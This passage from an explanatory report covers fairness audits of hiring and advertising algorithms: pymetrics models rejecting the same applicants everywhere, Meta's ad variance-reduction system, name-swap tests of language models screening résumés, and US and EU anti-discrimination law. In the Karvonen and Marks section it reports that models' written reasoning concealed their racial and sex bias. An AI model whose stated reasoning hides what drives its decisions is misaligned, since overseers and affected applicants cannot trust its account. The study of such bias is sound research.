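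When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions one at a time, 10.6 percent of the positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3 percent for Asian applicants. These figures allow for the positions that would fail by chance when hundreds are tested. About 26 percent of applications from Black candidates and 15 percent of those from Asian candidates went to positions that failed for their own group. If all applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most favored group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. The figure for Asian candidates is about a quarter of the applications they sent to those positions.

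The true numbers may be higher, since about 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. But the shortfall is measured against demographic parity, in the relaxed form of the four-fifths rule. The researchers had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not say how many of the 29,320 applications came from people who deserved a recommendation, or whether the models predicted job performance at all. The figures do show that aiming at a criterion during development is not enough. The vendor tries to remove bias from every model it builds, and some still failed on real applicants, as Amsterdam's did.

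### Rejection by every employer

In the same data, some people were rejected everywhere they applied, a harm that no comparison between groups can detect. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them, and neither were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If each position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3 percent would have been rejected by all four and about 0.02 percent by all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, which is a more careful comparison, and also found far more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

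Part of the reason is that pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them. If someone plays badly once, the same results count in their applications to every employer that uses the vendor during that time. In 42 cases, positions at different companies also shared a model.

Employers who judge separately may also agree, though, if some applicants really are weaker. To show that the pattern comes from the shared vendor, the researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, several firms rejected the same applicant no more often than expected by chance. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing to each employer, which removed most of the differences in quality that could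 make independent employers agree.

A simulation gives better evidence on whether rejected people were unsuitable for every job. The researchers had 495 of the models score 939 of the applicants, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But someone applying within a realistic range of jobs would need about 25 applications for a 99.9 percent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

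Each of these employers could satisfy calibration, equalized odds and demographic parity, and together they could still reject the same person for every job. This supports the view that studying a single algorithm is not enough. The problem affects individuals whether or not they share a protected trait.

### Meta's system for housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, for discrimination in deciding which users saw housing advertisements. The settlement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System to address racial and other disparities, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. The Justice Department later announced targets for the system and said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026.

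Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The eligible audience for an advertisement is everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. The variance is

½ Σ |share of eligible audience's views − share of this advertisement's views|,

where the sum runs over the groups and a view is one showing of an advertisement to one user. If men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's views but women get 60 percent of the views of a particular advertisement, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent. The system checks this figure while the advertisement runs, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to reduce it. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 81 percent must have a variance by estimated race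 of 10 percent or less.

This is demographic parity applied to who hears about an opportunity. The usual objection to demographic parity, that it ignores outcomes, is weaker here because people don't need qualifications to see an advertisement for a flat.

The auditors ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each on a budget of $20 for one day. They turned the system on for one advertisement in each pair by labeling it as housing. None of the advertisements was actually for housing, since Meta requires advertisers to label those. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it.

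That result is partly circular, because the auditors estimated the eligible audience's ad views, which they could not see, from the average audience of the advertisements the system had adjusted. Other figures do not depend on this estimate. For example, an advertisement for a hair product got 60 to 65 percent of its views from Black users without the system, and 43 to 44 percent with it.

The system also made advertising less effective. On average, an advertisement reached 9.8 percent fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of the six tests of the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement than before. This is leveling down, and the settlement's terms permit it because they limit the gap but set no minimum for the number of people reached.

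The formula has two further weaknesses:

- It counts views instead of people. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero if the target is half and half.
- The 81 percent target counts every advertisement equally. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19 percent had 79 percent of the views, so a platform could meet the target while leaving most views uncorrected.

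Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements but had not published targets for them. When the auditors labeled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, Black users accounted for 55 to 60 percent of the views, not much less than with no correction.

Imana and colleagues then divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, which parity did not require. But splitting the budget this way means openly sorting people by race and sex, whereas the part of Meta's system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or sex.

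### Changing the name on a résumé

Many employers now consider using language models to read résumés. Researchers test these models as they have long tested human recruiters, by changing only the name on an application. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) follows this design strictly and even keeps the same surname for the male and female versions within each racial group.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively white name. Each model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. The researchers then compared male and female names in the same way for 13 of the models. These are four of the results, in percentage points:

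| Model | Advantage of white names | Advantage of male names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (could be chance) | +0.1 (could be chance) |

The 2023 model favored white names by slightly more than the employers in the earlier field experiment had. None of the later models did, and nine of them significantly favored Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favored women.

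Such results depend heavily on the setting. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias when they gave models a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate. With the same instructions, adding a company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Changing the models' internal activity worked better than instructions. The researchers found the direction in which this activity differs, on average, between texts about Black and white people, and moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction. They did the same for sex, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting.

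A test that changes more than the name can produce a different result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words together. Women's versions had words such as "empathetic" and men's had words such as "decisive". All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 3 percent. When the researchers kept the descriptive words the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that were given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that were given the role of a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptive words.

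The models and tasks differed, so these findings don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues. A language model might select women for interviews more often than men and still produce lower salary recommendations for them.

### Which effect a changed name measures

A name test estimates the direct effect of a signal of race or sex at the moment of screening, although, as discussed earlier, a name may convey more than race. Because both versions of the résumé have the same history, a model can pass the test and still violate counterfactual fairness.

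Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to measure the other routes. They built 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that education, experience, names and addresses vary with race and sex roughly as they do in the population. They then divide the indirect effect of a trait on a model's score into the part that runs through education and experience, which they treat as business necessity, and the part that runs through name and address, which they call redlining. Suppose a model's scores for Black applicants are 5 points lower because of their education and experience but 5 points higher because of their names. An audit of average scores would find no gap, even though a name test would find a 5-point difference. The researchers report patterns of discrimination in the models they tested that a single total does not show. Their division treats every effect of education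 and experience as legitimate, which many people would dispute, and they acknowledge that other divisions are possible.

The average gap in a name test can also hide individual cases. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its answer with the name in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The reported gap of 2.1 points reflects only the difference between those two counts, whereas a criterion that protects individuals would count all 1,396. Even the most consistent later model changed its answer in 547 pairs. Some of these changes may not be about race, since swapping one white name for another might also change some answers.

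### What the law requires

A name test checks for something close to what American employment law calls disparate treatment. Disparate impact cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 begin with a comparison of selection rates, often by the four-fifths rule. If the employer then shows business necessity, an applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less disparity.

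The first step resembles demographic parity, but failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself make a practice illegal. The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, which treat it as a rule of thumb for enforcement. The guidelines also describe a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower without doing correspondingly worse at the job, an idea close to Eva's base rate tracking. Neither the guidelines nor Title VII require equal error rates.

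Group-specific thresholds are mostly illegal in American hiring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so an employer could not use Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets a threshold for each group. The employer is allowed to look for a different test with a smaller disparity and apply it to everyone. The law is less settled on how far a developer may take race into account while training such a test.

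Under the European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directive sets no figure like 80 percent. Using a separate threshold for each ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination, although member states may allow "positive action" to make up for disadvantages. In cases about sex, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men if the rule allows exceptions, but has rejected an automatic preference for less qualified women. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for hiring systems, such as risk assessment and monitoring, but does not prescribe a fairness criterion. Those duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission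 proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

In the United States, federal enforcement has changed more than the statutes have. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. However, an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

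New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example of an audit appears to combine data from all the employers that use a vendor's tool. An audit done that way would have missed the disparities the researchers found at pymetrics.
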